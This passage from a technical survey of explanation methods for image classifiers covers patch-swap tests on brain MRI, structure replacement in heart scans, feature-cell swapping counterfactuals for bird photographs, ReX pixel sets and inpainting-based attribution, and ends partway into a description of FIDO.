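A stronger test would use a network whose relevant region is already known. *Explainable AI Methods for Neuroimaging* (2025) describes suitable networks, trained to predict a measurement of one brain structure after a correction that limits the measurement to local anatomy. One network predicted the average brightness of the left pallidum, a small structure deep in the brain. Its predictions accounted for 74% of the variation between people, and for none of it when the pallidum was masked. If the references are chosen for their very different pallidum brightness, a Swap Test map of this network should highlight the left pallidum and little else.

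### Undoing atrophy, and what happens after retraining

It may seem natural to test an explanation method by training the network again and checking that the map stays the same. Thibeau-Sutre, Colliot and colleagues (2019), in *Visualization approach to assess the robustness of neural networks*, found a problem with this. Their method doesn't need a reference scan, because its input is a map that gives each voxel's probability of being grey matter, the tissue that Alzheimer's disease destroys. Raising a voxel to 1 therefore imitates the restoration of lost tissue. The altered image is

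x′ = (1 − m)·x + m·1

where m can take any value from 0 to 1 at each voxel. A computer searches for the mask that minimises

f(x′) + λ₁ · (size of m) + λ₂ · (roughness of m)

with f(x′) as the score for Alzheimer's disease. The result is a small, smooth region whose "restoration" makes the network classify patients as healthy.

The researchers trained five networks on different splits of the same data. All five reached a balanced accuracy (the average of the accuracies for patients and healthy people) between 0.86 and 0.90 on the test set. Each network's mask included at least one hippocampus and the neighbouring parahippocampal gyrus among its five strongest regions. The researchers also measured how densely each mask covered 120 atlas regions and scored the similarity between masks from 0 (no overlap) to 1 (the same distribution). Masks for different scans of the same patient had a similarity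 of 0.94, and masks for different patients 0.80. But when they retrained a network on identical data from a new random starting point, the similarity was only 0.69. A mask that made one network classify patients as healthy left the average Alzheimer's probability at 0.82 in a retrained network.

The explanation method seemed stable, because for any one network, masks from two separate patient datasets had similarities of 0.89 to 0.99. This suggests that the networks had learned to rely on different regions while performing about equally well. The comparison with different patients is a little uneven, because those masks came from single scans and had penalties 100 times as strong, while the retraining masks came from groups of patients. Still, a changed map after retraining doesn't show that the method is faulty. A Swap Test map describes one trained network, and another network with the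 same accuracy may need its own.

Setting every voxel in a region to "certainly grey matter" doesn't produce a healthy brain, since real regions also contain white matter and fluid. Thibeau-Sutre and colleagues add that the method makes no sense for ordinary MRI scans, where higher values only mean brighter voxels. They write that ordinary scans would require a healthy image of the same patient, which later researchers have tried to generate.

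### Patch size, alignment and seams

Copying from a real scan supplies realistic tissue, but the investigator must still choose the size of the cube. Nigri and colleagues found 20 voxels a good compromise, because smaller cubes locate evidence more precisely but produce noisier maps. A fixed grid can also divide the hippocampus between neighbouring cubes, so neither contains enough of it to change the score. The investigator could instead swap whole anatomical regions defined by an atlas. According to the 2022 review, Rieke and colleagues obtained less scattered maps when they occluded atlas regions instead of sliding a cube across the brain.

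Affine registration matches two brains only roughly. Their overall size and position can agree while their folds and fluid-filled spaces differ. A cube may cut across a patient's enlarged ventricle and place half of it against solid tissue in the reference. The network could respond to this mismatch instead of the atrophy.

Non-linear registration, which warps each brain to fit the atlas, would reduce such mismatches. But it could also stretch a shrunken hippocampus back towards its normal size and remove the evidence being tested. In *Morphometric Explanations for Deep Learning Based Neuroimaging Classifiers*, Arudkar, Evans and colleagues (2026) chose affine registration for their Parkinson's disease study to avoid distorting the anatomy.

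Even well-aligned cubes leave seams, since brightness and texture can change abruptly at all six faces. Scaling the whole scan can't remove gradual changes in brightness across it, so Arudkar and colleagues correct these in a separate step. Blending the edges would soften the seams but also alter tissue outside the cube. A composite with visible seams may be out-of-distribution too, though less so than a blanked scan. Swapping cubes between two healthy scans would show how much of a swap's effect comes from the seams and from ordinary differences between people.

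*Skull-stripping induces shortcut learning in MRI-based Alzheimer's disease classification* (2025) links skull stripping, the first step of the Swap Test, to shortcuts, which are features that predict the label in the training data but aren't signs of the disease. If the outline left by skull stripping is such a feature, a cube from the brain's surface will carry part of it into the reference scan. A bright spot near the surface could then reflect the stripping software rather than the cortex.

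### Choosing comparable people

A swapped cube carries every difference between the two brains in that region, not only those caused by the disease. Brains shrink with normal ageing, so a cube from an 85-year-old patient could raise the Alzheimer's score of a 60-year-old's scan even if the patient's tissue were typical for that age. The Swap Test picks its references at random from the opposite class, and averaging over five of them reduces the effect of individual quirks. But it can't remove a difference that all five share, such as being younger than the patient.

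Matching the reference scan to the patient by age and sex addresses part of the problem. Nigri and colleagues' networks take age and sex as inputs alongside the scan, so if the reference and the patient differ in either, there is no correct value to enter for a composite of their scans.

Scanners are harder to match. Arudkar and colleagues trained their Parkinson's classifier on patients and healthy people of similar age and the same sex, but all the patients came from one study, and only about a sixth of the healthy people did. A healthy reference drawn at random would therefore come from another study about five times out of six. Swapping patches would then introduce the other study's scanners and settings along with the healthy tissue. If the classifier had learned to recognise the study, nearly every cube could seem to contain evidence of disease.

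Matching also narrows the comparison, as any choice of reference set does. If the references are the same age as the patient, the map shows what distinguishes the patient from healthy people of that age, which is usually closer to what a doctor wants to know.

### Replacing parts of the heart

*MiMICRI* (Guo, Deng and colleagues, 2024) is a software tool for heart scans that lets users choose both the reference scans and the anatomy to replace. Segmentation software outlines the cavity of the left ventricle, the muscular wall around it (the myocardium) and the cavity of the right ventricle. The user picks one or more of these structures, then filters the reference scans by characteristics such as age. The program lines up the centres of the matching structures in the two scans and copies pixels outwards from the centre. MiMICRI works in the removal direction.

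The researchers tested this method on a classifier that predicts high blood pressure. The classifier had labelled 21 of 100 scans as hypertensive. The researchers exchanged structures in both directions between each of these scans and each of the other 79, so each row of the table covers 3,318 composites.

| Replaced structures | Share of predictions that changed |
|---|---|
| Left cavity | 15.7% |
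| Left wall | 0% |
| Right cavity | 14.9% |
| Left cavity and left wall | 19.3% |
| Left wall and right cavity | 23.0% |
| Left cavity and right cavity | 14.2% |
| All three | 23.6% |

Doctors expect high blood pressure to thicken the left wall, so the zero is surprising. A cardiologist who reviewed the tool explained that the wall and the cavity border each other, so "you can't change one without the other." Putting a thin wall around a cavity that had a thick one leaves a gap or an overlap. Replacing the wall together with the right cavity, instead of the cavity alone, increased the share of changed predictions from 14.9% to 23.0%, so the zero doesn't mean that the classifier ignores the wall.

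Guo and colleagues conclude that the classifier has correctly learned to associate heart structures with high blood pressure. But in the last row, more than three quarters of the predictions stayed the same after all three structures were replaced, so the classifier may rely heavily on something else in the image. The cardiologist raised this possibility and mentioned abdominal fat. The classifier was also weak, ranking a random hypertensive scan above a random non-hypertensive one only 65% of the time, where guessing would achieve 50%.

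The cardiologist and a data scientist who had worked on brain imaging reviewed the tool. Both found it easier to interpret than common heatmaps because it uses structures that clinicians recognise. The data scientist thought that filtering by demographics might be unnecessary if the model had not received those variables in training, but the cardiologist considered it essential to compare people with similar clinical characteristics. The cardiologist's point is stronger here, since an image can contain information about age or weight even if the model never receives them as numbers.

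The cardiologist also found composites with anatomy that would be impossible in a real patient, including one with a double wall in the right ventricle. The researchers had checked a sample of composites by rerunning the segmentation software, which recognised the structures well, so this check can miss errors that a specialist would notice. The data scientist thought the method was better suited to organs with clearly bounded parts than to the folds of the brain's cortex, which vary between people.

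### Replacing regions until the class changes

*Patchhealer* (Lane, Valko and colleagues, 2024) uses MiMICRI's copying procedure to produce counterfactual images. The program divides a chest X-ray into segments of similar pixels and replaces them one at a time with segments from an X-ray of the opposite class, either "healthy" or "enlarged heart", until the classifier's prediction changes. This worked in about 85% of cases but required replacing roughly three fifths of the image. The resulting image contains more of the source X-ray than of the original, so the change of class is weak evidence of which part mattered. In early tests, people who chose the segments themselves replaced 30% of the pixels on average.

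PatchHealer also has a second network that checks whether each composite still looks like a chest X-ray. The researchers trained it on X-rays with patches that were plain white or taken from heart ultrasounds or CT scans. With a separate network for each patch type, accuracy was 98% to 99% for CT patches but only 84% to 85% for white ones. A single network for all three types was about 80% accurate. None of these tests covers the actual risk, which is that a piece of one person's X-ray doesn't fit another's. The training data included no such composites labelled as fake, so the network could classify an X-ray showing a heart with two outlines as real.

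Two methods from 2026 compare a scan with another class without copying a patch. In *Generating Medical Image Counterfactuals using Causal Explanations*, Kelly, Yaacov and colleagues (2026) start from a brain slice that a classifier labels tumour-free and find the most similar slice that it labels as containing a tumour. In the second slice, they identify a small set of pixels that still produces the "tumour" label when all other pixels are replaced with a fixed value. They then mark a rectangle at the same location in the first slice and shift its pixels step by step towards the values in that set until the label changes. If no shift works, they enlarge the rectangle.

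One version of the method changed the label of 85% of 560 slices while keeping each image close to the original on a measure of visual similarity. Pasting the whole set of pixels replaced a much larger part of the image, and in examples from a second test on skin photographs it replaced the entire lesion. But the shifting method transfers brightness without shape, so the result can show that tumour-like brightness is enough for the classifier even when nothing in the picture resembles a tumour. Kelly and colleagues accept this because they aim to audit the classifier, not to simulate disease. They smooth the rectangle's edges, but the published algorithm does this after the last query to the classifier, so a careful user would run the smoothed image through the classifier again.

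A swapped cube carries shape, brightness and texture together, so a Swap Test map can't show which of them mattered. Arudkar and colleagues instead change shape while leaving tissue brightness largely alone. They train a generative model to bend a scan smoothly, without seams, until their Parkinson's classifier labels it differently. When they bent only a region containing the midbrain, the label switched to "Parkinson's" for 93% of healthy scans and to "healthy" for 99% of patients' scans.

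Warping everything except the midbrain to look healthy also changed the label from Parkinson's to healthy in about 96% of the patients' scans. The patients' real midbrains were therefore rarely enough to preserve the Parkinson's label when the rest of the brain looked healthy, although an artificially diseased midbrain was nearly always enough to produce it. The generated changes may be larger than the differences between real patients and healthy people. Copying tissue from a real scan avoids that exaggeration but introduces seams and imperfect alignment.

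## Copying regions from an image of another class

Registration aligns brain scans, so copying a cube from one scan to the same coordinates in another can replace one hippocampus with the other. Photographs of birds are not aligned this way. If one bird is perched facing left and another is flying away, the same square of pixels may contain a beak in one photograph and sky in the other. Copying a part between photographs therefore requires choosing both where to take it from and where to put it.

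In *Counterfactual Visual Explanations*, Goyal, Wu and colleagues (2019) used the classifier's scores to decide which regions to replace and which to copy in their place. They start with a query image I that a network assigns to class c and a reference image I′ that it assigns to another class, c′. They then look for the fewest regions that change the prediction to c′ when copied from I′ into I. In their opening example, the network labels a bird "crested auklet", and the search highlights its beak and the beak of a red-faced cormorant. If the bird's beak looked like the cormorant's, the network would be more likely to label it "red-faced cormorant".

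### Swapping cells of a feature map

A convolutional network turns an image into a coarse grid of cells. Each cell holds a list of numbers describing what the network has detected in and around one part of the image. Goyal and colleagues cut the network at this grid. In their notation, f is only the first half, which turns the image into the grid, and g is the second half, which turns the grid into a log-probability for each class. Their bird classifier is a VGG-16 network with a grid of 7×7 cells and 512 numbers per cell. The edited grid is

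f(I*) = (1 − a)∘f(I) + a∘P f(I′)

The vector a has one entry per cell, 1 to replace the cell and 0 to keep it, so it serves as the mask m. The permutation matrix P rearranges the reference cells, so any of them can go in any position. The operation ∘ multiplies every number in a cell by that cell's entry in a.

Suppose the query grid has three cells (short beak, plain wing, sky) and the reference grid has (branch, barred wing, hooked beak). If P exchanges the first and third reference cells and a = (1, 0, 0), the edited grid is (hooked beak, plain wing, sky).

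Replacing every cell would turn the query into the reference, which changes the class but explains nothing. Goyal and colleagues therefore want as few 1s in a as possible. Trying every combination soon becomes impractical, because a 7×7 grid allows 2,401 single swaps and about 2.8 million pairs of swaps. They use a greedy search instead:

1. Run f once on each image.
2. Try every reference cell in every query position, and run g on each edited grid.
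3. Keep the swap that gives c′ the highest log-probability.
4. Stop if c′ now scores higher than c. Otherwise, search again for the next swap.

A greedy search can miss the smallest set of swaps that changes the label. Suppose copying the hooked beak and the barred wing together changes the label, but copying either one alone has almost no effect, while replacing the sky with the branch helps slightly. The search will copy the branch first and use three swaps when two are enough.

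For larger grids, Goyal and colleagues replace step 2 with gradient descent. They let the entries of a be any non-negative weights that sum to 1, and do the same for each row of P, so a query cell can be partly replaced by a blend of reference cells. A penalty on spread-out weights can push the solution back towards a single pair. On the bird photographs, this relaxation found the same swap as the exhaustive search in 79.98% of cases, and on average it reached 92% of the best possible probability for c′.

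### What it took to change one bird into another

The researchers first tested the search on a problem with a known answer, a 3×3 grid in which one cell contains a circle, triangle or square. The search picked the correct cell in both images every time. They then applied it to a standard set of photographs of 200 bird species, on which their network was 79.4% accurate. Changing the label took an average of 7.4 swaps (about 15% of the photograph's grid) when they chose the other species at random, and 5.3 swaps (about 11%) when they chose a similar one.

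The swapped cells lay on the bird 97% of the time, usually near a body part that people had marked in the photographs. But the two cells contained the same body part only 20% of the time. In one example, the search replaced a bird's head with the long legs of the reference bird. Such a swap may accurately show what influences this network's output, but a reader learns little about either species from it.

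The composite pictures can also mislead because the method swaps cells in the grid, while Goyal and colleagues paste pixels only to visualise the swap. Each cell corresponds to a square of 32×32 pixels in a 224-pixel image, but its numbers depend on a much larger area. *Making Heads or Tails* (Vandenhende, Mahajan and colleagues, 2022), which extends the method, puts that area at 212 pixels across for VGG-16, nearly the whole image. A "beak" cell can therefore bring along information about the reference bird's posture and background that does not appear in the pasted square.

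Neighbouring cells of a real photograph also encode overlapping areas, so they are consistent with each other. A transplanted cell may be inconsistent with its neighbours, which makes the edited grid out-of-distribution for g even though no seam is visible. Running the pasted picture through the whole network would show whether it also receives the new label. If it doesn't, the picture illustrates the explanation but is not itself a counterfactual image.

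Goyal and colleagues also tested whether the highlighted regions help people learn. They asked 26 graduate students in machine learning to tell pairs of bird species apart. Each session had nine training images and five test images. After a wrong answer in training, students saw one of three kinds of feedback.

| Feedback after a wrong answer | Test accuracy |
|---|---|
| Highlighted regions from the swap | 78.8% |
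| Heatmap from Grad-CAM, a gradient-based method | 74.3% |
| Only that the answer was wrong | 71.1% |

The advantage over no explanation was significant at only the 87% confidence level, and the advantage over the heatmap at 51%, while researchers usually require 95%. The difference from the heatmap could easily be chance, and Goyal and colleagues call for further study. Nine people with no knowledge of machine learning scored 72.4% with the highlighted regions and 61.7% without them. Even a decisive result would show only that the two species differ visibly in the highlighted places, because people could learn well from a map of real differences that the network ignores.

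### Which class and which photograph

The explanation depends on both the reference class and the photograph chosen from it. When Goyal and colleagues kept the class c′ and changed the reference photograph, the search chose the same query cell for its first swap 78% of the time. When they changed the class, agreement fell to 42%. Random choices among the 49 cells would agree about 2% of the time, or somewhat more often if limited to cells showing the bird.

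The lower figure is acceptable because the beak may distinguish an auklet from a cormorant, while the wing distinguishes it from some other species. An explanation of this kind therefore has to specify the contrasting class, just as an attribution map has to specify its substitute. The 22% disagreement within a class is harder to justify, because it comes from which photograph the investigator happened to pick.

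A random class is rarely a good choice, since people seldom need to know why a network didn't choose a very different class, such as "pelican" for a sparrow. Goyal and colleagues also tried the species with the most similar attributes, such as wing colour and beak shape, which requires attribute labels. Vandenhende and colleagues instead use the species that the network most often confuses with the query's class. They compared the two rules and found almost no difference in the results, partly because both often select the same species.

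When the network has misclassified an image, the natural class to copy from is the correct one. In one of Goyal and colleagues' examples, the network labelled a red-winged blackbird "bronzed cowbird". The red patch on the bird's wing was hard to see, and the search copied a red patch from a clearer photograph. This suggests that the network had learned the right feature but the original photograph didn't show it clearly, which calls for a different remedy than if the network had never learned the feature.

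Zhang, Yin and Lee (2025), in *Towards Fine-Grained Interpretability*, designed a method for misclassified images. It replaces the query cell that contributes most to the prediction with a similar cell from a pool of 20 correctly classified images, and repeats this until the network gives the right label or 100 replacements have been made. To rank the query cells, the method fades each one and its surroundings towards zero and records how far the score falls. This is blanking inside the network, and a zero there is no more certain to mean "absent" than a black pixel is in an image. Zhang and colleagues present the fall in score as an approximate Shapley value, but it measures only the effect of removing a cell while every other cell stays in place.

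### Matching wing with wing

Vandenhende and colleagues tried to stop the search from trading heads for legs. They added a second network, u, which describes each cell in a way that makes cells with the same body part similar. The strength of the match between query cell i and reference cell j is

match(i, j) = exp(uᵢ·u′ⱼ / τ) / Σₖ exp(uᵢ·u′ₖ / τ)

where uᵢ·u′ⱼ is a dot product that measures how alike the two descriptions are, and the sum runs over all reference cells. The constant τ, set to 0.1, controls how strongly the formula favours the closest match. The search then picks the swap with the highest value of

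log(probability of c′) + λ · log(match)

with λ = 0.4. Suppose putting legs in place of a head gives c′ a probability of 0.6 with a match of 0.01, and putting one beak in place of another gives 0.4 with a match of 0.5. With natural logarithms, the totals are −2.35 and −1.19, so the search swaps the beaks, although the legs would have moved the classifier further.

The bird classifier's own features were poor at matching body parts. The classifier is trained to separate one kind of beak from another, so its features for two beaks are far apart. With a single reference image, using these features for u matched the same body part in 10.1% of swaps. Features from a network trained on general photographs without labels raised this to 22.0%, almost as high as the 22.2% from a detector trained on marked bird parts.

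A single photograph may also lack a suitable part, because the wing is folded or the feet are behind a branch. Vandenhende and colleagues therefore search several reference images of the same class. This multiplies the number of possible swaps, and running g on all of them is slow. Dot products are fast to compute, so the method uses them to match cells first, then runs g only on the best-matching 10% of cell pairs. The table shows the effect of each change on the bird photographs with VGG-16.

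| Search | Cells near a body part | Same part in both images | Swaps needed | Seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original greedy search | 54.6% | 8.3% | 5.5 | 0.81 |
| With matching | 52.1% | 22.0% | 6.8 | 1.02 |
| With several reference images | 65.6% | 13.8% | 3.5 | 9.98 |
| With both | 69.2% | 36.0% | 3.8 | 10.82 |
| With both, best 10% of pairs only | 68.5% | 35.3% | 3.9 | 1.15 |

The 8.3% in the first row is well below the 20% that Goyal and colleagues reported for the same method. The way of choosing the class doesn't explain the gap, since the attribute rule gave 8.6%. It is therefore safer to compare figures within the table than across the two papers.

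Matching alone increased the number of swaps from 5.5 to 6.8, because the search had to pass over swaps that changed the classifier's output more. Using several reference images more than offset this increase by giving the search more wings and beaks to choose from. On a harder set of 1,486 bird species, the complete method raised the same-part rate from 11.5% to 36.9% and cut the number of swaps from 5.5 to 4.3.

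Vandenhende and colleagues attribute the seemingly low rate of 35% mainly to the measure, which represents each body part by one marked point near its centre. A wing can stretch over two cells while its point lies in only one, so a correct wing-for-wing swap may count as a mismatch. This problem affects every method in the table.

The minimum number of swaps needed to change the prediction also depends on the layer at which the investigator splits the network. In the last layer of ResNet-50, each cell draws on an area 299 pixels wide, which is larger than the image. Splitting the network at an earlier layer, where each cell draws on a smaller area, reduced the average from 8.0 swaps to 3.2. A comparison of two networks' swap counts is therefore weak evidence of which one relies on more of the image.

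Vandenhende and colleagues argue that their explanations stay faithful to the classifier because the second network never influences the class that the edited grid receives. That is true of the final prediction, but the second network does influence which of many possible edits the reader sees. If a classifier responds most strongly to legs where a head should be, the matching term will tend to hide this. Running the search with λ at 0 and at 0.4 would show how much the demand for readable swaps changes which edits are selected.

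People seem to learn more from matched parts. Vandenhende and colleagues hired 25 online workers to learn 155 pairs of bird species from highlighted regions. Accuracy was 80.5% with their method and 76.7% with Goyal and colleagues' method. On the image pairs where the new method most outperformed the older one at matching parts, the scores were 82.1% and 64.3%. Those pairs are by design the ones on which the older method performs worst, so the 18-point gap shows that people learn poorly from mismatched parts but doesn't measure the new method's typical advantage.

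### Keeping the edits on the animal

Two matching cells may both show background, such as leaves or water. Zhang, Yin and Lee (2025), in *Semantic Prioritization in Visual Counterfactual Explanations*, consider swapping such cells confusing and wasteful, and exclude them with two tools. LayerCAM, a heatmap method, scores how much each query cell contributes to the prediction. Segment Anything, a general model for outlining objects, produces a mask that separates the animal from its background. Multiplying the scores by the mask gives each cell on the animal a weight and each background cell a zero.

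The search then ranks the query cells by weight and keeps the top ones until they hold half of the total weight. It pairs them with animal cells from 20 reference images, keeps the most similar fifth of the pairs, and runs g only on those. The table compares this weighted segmentation with the two earlier methods when each runs until the label changes.

| Images and network | Same part: greedy search | Same part: matching | Same part: weighted segmentation | Swaps: greedy search | Swaps: matching | Swaps: weighted segmentation |
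|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Birds, VGG-16 | 8.3% | 35.3% | 36.5% | 5.5 | 3.9 | 3.8 |
| Birds, ResNet-50 | 6.8% | 30.2% | 29.1% | 3.6 | 3.2 | 3.0 |
| Dogs, VGG-16 | 3.7% | 16.4% | 17.5% | 6.3 | 6.6 | 5.9 |
| Dogs, ResNet-50 | 3.6% | 16.7% | 18.2% | 4.3 | 4.8 | 4.2 |

The gains over matching are small, and on birds with ResNet-50 the same-part rate fell slightly. For the first swap alone it fell more, from 36.1% to 29.4%. Zhang and colleagues explain that the most important region of one species is often not the most important in the other. The share of cells near a body part rose by one or two percentage points in all four rows, but some of that gain may arise because the researchers prompted Segment Anything with the same marked points used in this measure.

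A stricter filter can also leave some images with no counterfactual. When the search kept only the top cells holding 10% of the total weight, the number of images with a counterfactual fell from 4,407 to 2,413. In *Looking in the Mirror*, Chowdhury, Phan and colleagues (2025) criticize region-replacement methods in general because they often fail to find a counterfactual and produce images that are hard to interpret. They prefer to generate the altered image from the classifier's features.

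Excluding the background is a more serious limitation for anyone looking for faults. A classifier might recognise seabirds by the water behind them, and a search confined to the bird could never show this. Restricting the search to the lungs would likewise have hidden the fault in the COVID-19 classifiers that relied on the edges of X-rays. Zhang and colleagues accept that depending on an outside segmentation model may make the explanations less interpretable, and they hope to replace it with information from inside the network. The mask is helpful for teaching people about birds, but an auditor should search the whole image first.

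### Moving a healthy scan towards a tumour's pixel values

The tumour method of Kelly and colleagues also borrows from an image of another class, but it changes pixels instead of feature cells and transfers brightness without shape. They regard the 2019 cell swap as their closest predecessor and criticise it for copying whatever changes the score without first checking that the classifier relied on that content in the reference image. Their method checks this in advance. For every training image that the classifier labels diseased, a program called ReX finds and stores a small set of pixels that is enough to keep the label. Given a healthy query image, the method retrieves the diseased image with the smallest pixel-by-pixel (Euclidean) distance and sorts the distinct pixel values in its stored set into a list. It then places a rectangle on the query at the median position of that set, or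 wherever a doctor chooses. It shifts the pixel values inside the rectangle step by step towards the nearest value on the list and then further along the list, before trying a larger rectangle.

For example, if the list were 0.55, 0.70 and 0.90, a pixel with a value of 0.40 would first move towards 0.55 and later towards the higher values. The procedure uses no randomness or trained generator, so a second run gives the same image.

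Kelly and colleagues tested the method on all 560 brain slices and 277 photographs of skin lesions that their classifiers labelled negative. Some of these images showed disease that the classifier had missed. An attempt succeeded if the label changed and the new image stayed within a set distance of the original. They used two distances, both of which are 0 for identical images. LPIPS compares images through a neural network's features and tracks human judgements of similarity fairly well. The other, based on SSIM, compares local brightness, contrast and structure.

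| Images | Success | LPIPS limit | SSIM distance limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 560 brain slices | 85% | 0.25 | 0.20 |
| 277 skin photographs | 67% | 0.48 | 0.21 |

These results come from the better of two versions. Its stored sets are necessary as well as sufficient, so blanking them would also change the diseased image's label.

The researchers compared the procedure with three alternatives. Naive pasting copies the whole stored set into the query image. GANterfactual uses a generative adversarial network (GAN), which learns to make images that a second network can't distinguish from real ones. MoPaDi uses a diffusion model, which generates images by gradually removing noise. Under tight limits on distance from the original image, shifting the pixels succeeded most often. The GAN changed the label of most brain slices and the diffusion model also produced successful counterfactuals, but their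 images were much further from the originals. On skin photographs with looser limits, both generators and pasting necessary and sufficient sets succeeded more often than shifting the pixels.

The ranking of the methods therefore depends on how much change the investigator will accept, and a tight limit favours a method built to change one small area. The test also used the generators' default settings, which may not suit these datasets. Whatever the limit, the GAN has another weakness. Its output images resembled each other far more than the original images did, which suggests that it had learned one transformation and applied it to everyone. Such images are little help in finding what would have to change in a particular patient's scan.

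### Whether an audit needs realistic images

The shifted rectangles don't look like tumours, but Kelly and colleagues argue that they don't have to for an audit. A generator has learned what scans look like, so when a generated image changes the label, it is hard to tell which changes the classifier required and which the generator added. The most informative image is then the one closest to the original that the classifier labels as diseased. If a change that no doctor would call disease is enough to change the label, the audit has found a fault that a generator trained to produce realistic disease might have hidden.

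Some researchers who generally want realistic images support this. Bender, Herrmann and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Desiderata-Driven Design of Visual Counterfactual Explainers*, write that a poor image that correctly shows which features the model uses is worth more than a polished one that doesn't. *Faithful Model Explanations through Energy-Constrained Conformal Counterfactuals* (2023) goes further, arguing that a counterfactual should be plausible only if the model has learned plausible features. Otherwise, a convincing image makes the model look better than it is.

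Adversarial examples, which are images with tiny changes, often invisible to people, that make a network misclassify them, also change the label and stay close to the original. *Semantics and explanation* (2020) points out that such an explanation and an adversarial example have the same formal definition, the nearest image that the network assigns to another class. A faint pattern of noise would pass Kelly and colleagues' test of success while staying closer to the original than any of their rectangles, but it would explain nothing to a doctor.

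Freiesleben (2020), in *The Intriguing Relation Between Counterfactual Explanations and Adversarial Examples*, finds that the two differ in their relation to the true label and in how far they may be from the original input. An adversarial example has to be misclassified. By this definition, a healthy slice that receives the label "tumour" because of a brighter rectangle is an adversarial example as well as an explanation. If the slice had a tumour that the classifier had missed, the same change would produce the correct label, so the result would not be an adversarial example.

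Kelly and colleagues' procedure has some protection against meaningless noise, because it moves a whole block of pixels towards values found in real diseased images and can't adjust each pixel freely. But even this limited search can still find a change that exploits a quirk of the network. Bender and colleagues say that a faithful counterfactual must make a change that is plausible in practice and that the classifier responds to strongly. They warn that the smallest change that works may exploit a local irregularity in the classifier, even among perfectly realistic images.

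*Towards Fast and Disentangled Counterfactuals for Visual Foundation Models* (2026) takes the opposite position to Kelly and colleagues and makes realism part of the definition of faithfulness. It also requires very similar images to receive the new class, and the change to point straight across the boundary between the classes. Since nobody can check these conditions directly, it trains the classifier again and calculates

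non-adversarial rate = changes of label that also occur in the retrained model / all changes of label

If 70 out of 100 altered images also change the retrained model's label, the rate is 0.7.

This is a reasonable test for someone who wants to learn about the classes, but it can reject the weaknesses an auditor is looking for. Two equally accurate networks may rely on different regions, as the retrained Alzheimer's classifiers did, so a change that works on only one of them may still reveal a real weakness in the network a hospital has installed. The requirement about very similar images is more useful to an auditor, who could move the rectangle by a pixel or two, or vary its brightness slightly, and see whether the new label holds.

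Kelly and colleagues are right that an image doesn't need to look real to show that a certain change makes a certain classifier report a tumour. The broader claim that the classifier uses the same cue on ordinary scans requires evidence from images that could occur in a clinic, because a network may respond to a bright rectangle in a way that it never responds to tissue. Kelly and colleagues haven't yet tested whether clinicians find the images useful for auditing.

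### Blanking one step earlier

The stored pixel sets come from blanking parts of an image, although the altered scan itself contains no blank patches. ReX divides an image into four parts, covers each combination of parts with a fixed value, "typically 0", and records which combinations of uncovered parts keep the label. It divides those parts further, repeats the process from new random divisions, and ranks the pixels by how often they appear in successful combinations. It then restores pixels to a blank image in that order until the label returns. The resulting set is enough to produce the label when all other pixels have that fixed value.

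Kelly, Chanchal and Blake (2025), in *I Am Big, You Are Little; I Am Right, You Are Wrong*, used ReX to compare 15 classifiers of everyday photographs. They acknowledge that virtually every image ReX creates along the way is out-of-distribution. The average pixel set covered 5% to 25% of the image, depending on the classifier, so the final test image was 75% to 95% filler. The classifier's confidence in the label could be very low. In defence of ReX, they note that its sets almost always overlap the object as people outline it.

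The choice of fill can change which part of an image the explanation picks out. In *3D ReX*, Navaratnarajah, Martin and colleagues (2025) trained a classifier to recognise strokes, using brain scans from 1,236 people, and it reached 97% accuracy on test scans. They then ran a three-dimensional version of ReX with three fills. Zeros produced explanations that overlapped the damaged tissue. Patches from a healthy scan produced explanations in a different part of the brain, and the average brightness of stroke patients' scans produced nothing interpretable. This was a small demonstration, and the researchers call for larger experiments. Overlap with the damage doesn't prove that zero was the right fill, because a classifier can recognise stroke patients by something other than the damage.

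For Kelly and colleagues' counterfactuals, a different fill could change both the position of the rectangle and the list of values. It couldn't undo a change of label, because the classifier gave that label to an image without blanks. But the zero fill could direct the search to an unhelpful place, so that it needs a larger rectangle than necessary or finds nothing, and some of the unsuccessful attempts may have failed for this reason. The zero fill also weakens the claim that every altered pixel traces back to evidence the classifier uses, since that evidence was identified on images that were mostly zeros. Repeating the search with stored sets based on healthy tissue would show how much the counterfactuals depend on the original fill.

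## Filling a region from its surroundings with a generative model

Inpainting generates a region's content from the pixels around it, which avoids the mismatches that copied patches can cause. An ideal inpainter would draw each fill from the conditional distribution of the region given the rest of the image, p(x_r | rest). Real inpainters only approximate this distribution, so the results depend heavily on which one the investigator uses.

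### Sampling a patch from its border

Zintgraf, Cohen and colleagues (2017), in *Visualizing Deep Neural Network Decisions*, made the conditional distribution manageable with two assumptions: a pixel depends mostly on its near neighbours, and it does so in the same way everywhere in the image. Their version of Prediction Difference Analysis slides a window of 10×10 pixels across the image and surrounds it with a larger one of 14×14. The 96 pixels between the two squares are the only surroundings it takes into account. It draws ten fills from a multivariate normal distribution, which describes each pixel's average and the correlation between every pair of pixels. It then averages the classifier's probabilities over the ten fills and calculates

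weight of evidence = log₂ odds(c | x) − log₂ odds(c | rest), where odds = p / (1 − p)

If the probability of class c drops from 0.9 to an average of 0.5, the odds fall from 9:1 to 1:1 and the weight of evidence is 3.17. A drop from 0.99 to 0.9 gives a slightly larger weight. Each pixel's score is the average weight of evidence over all the windows that covered it.

A pixel scores highly only if it matters to the classifier and is hard to predict from its neighbours. On a photograph of a saxophone, marginal substitutes (the same window copied from other photographs) gave a lot of weight to easily predicted pixels, while conditional substitutes produced a map that followed the object more closely. Zintgraf and colleagues consider this an improvement, but whether marginal or conditional substitutes are better is disputed.

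A normal distribution can continue a colour gradient across ten pixels, but it can't generate an eye. It fills a window in the middle of an elephant's flank with more flank, so replacing a single window doesn't remove the elephant. The method took 20 to 70 minutes per photograph, depending on the classifier. On brain scans, where the second assumption fails, telling the sampler roughly where in the brain the window lay made the maps slightly easier to interpret. Zintgraf and colleagues expected better generative models to give predictable pixels even less weight, but to need more computation.

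### Learning which pixels to replace

Chang, Creager and colleagues (2018), in *Explaining Image Classifiers by Counterfactual Generation*, used a stronger generator and let the region take any shape. Their method, FIDO, averages the score over a generator's fills for region r, which is known as marginalisation:

p(c | rest) = E[p(c | rest, x_r)], where x_r comes from p_G(x_r | rest)

Here p_G is the generator's distribution, standing in for the true conditional one.

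An image of 224×224 pixels has 2^50,176 possible regions, far too many to try. FIDO instead gives each pixel u its own probability of replacement, θ_u, and draws a mask by tossing one biased coin per pixel:

m_u = 1 with probability θ_u, and 0 otherwise

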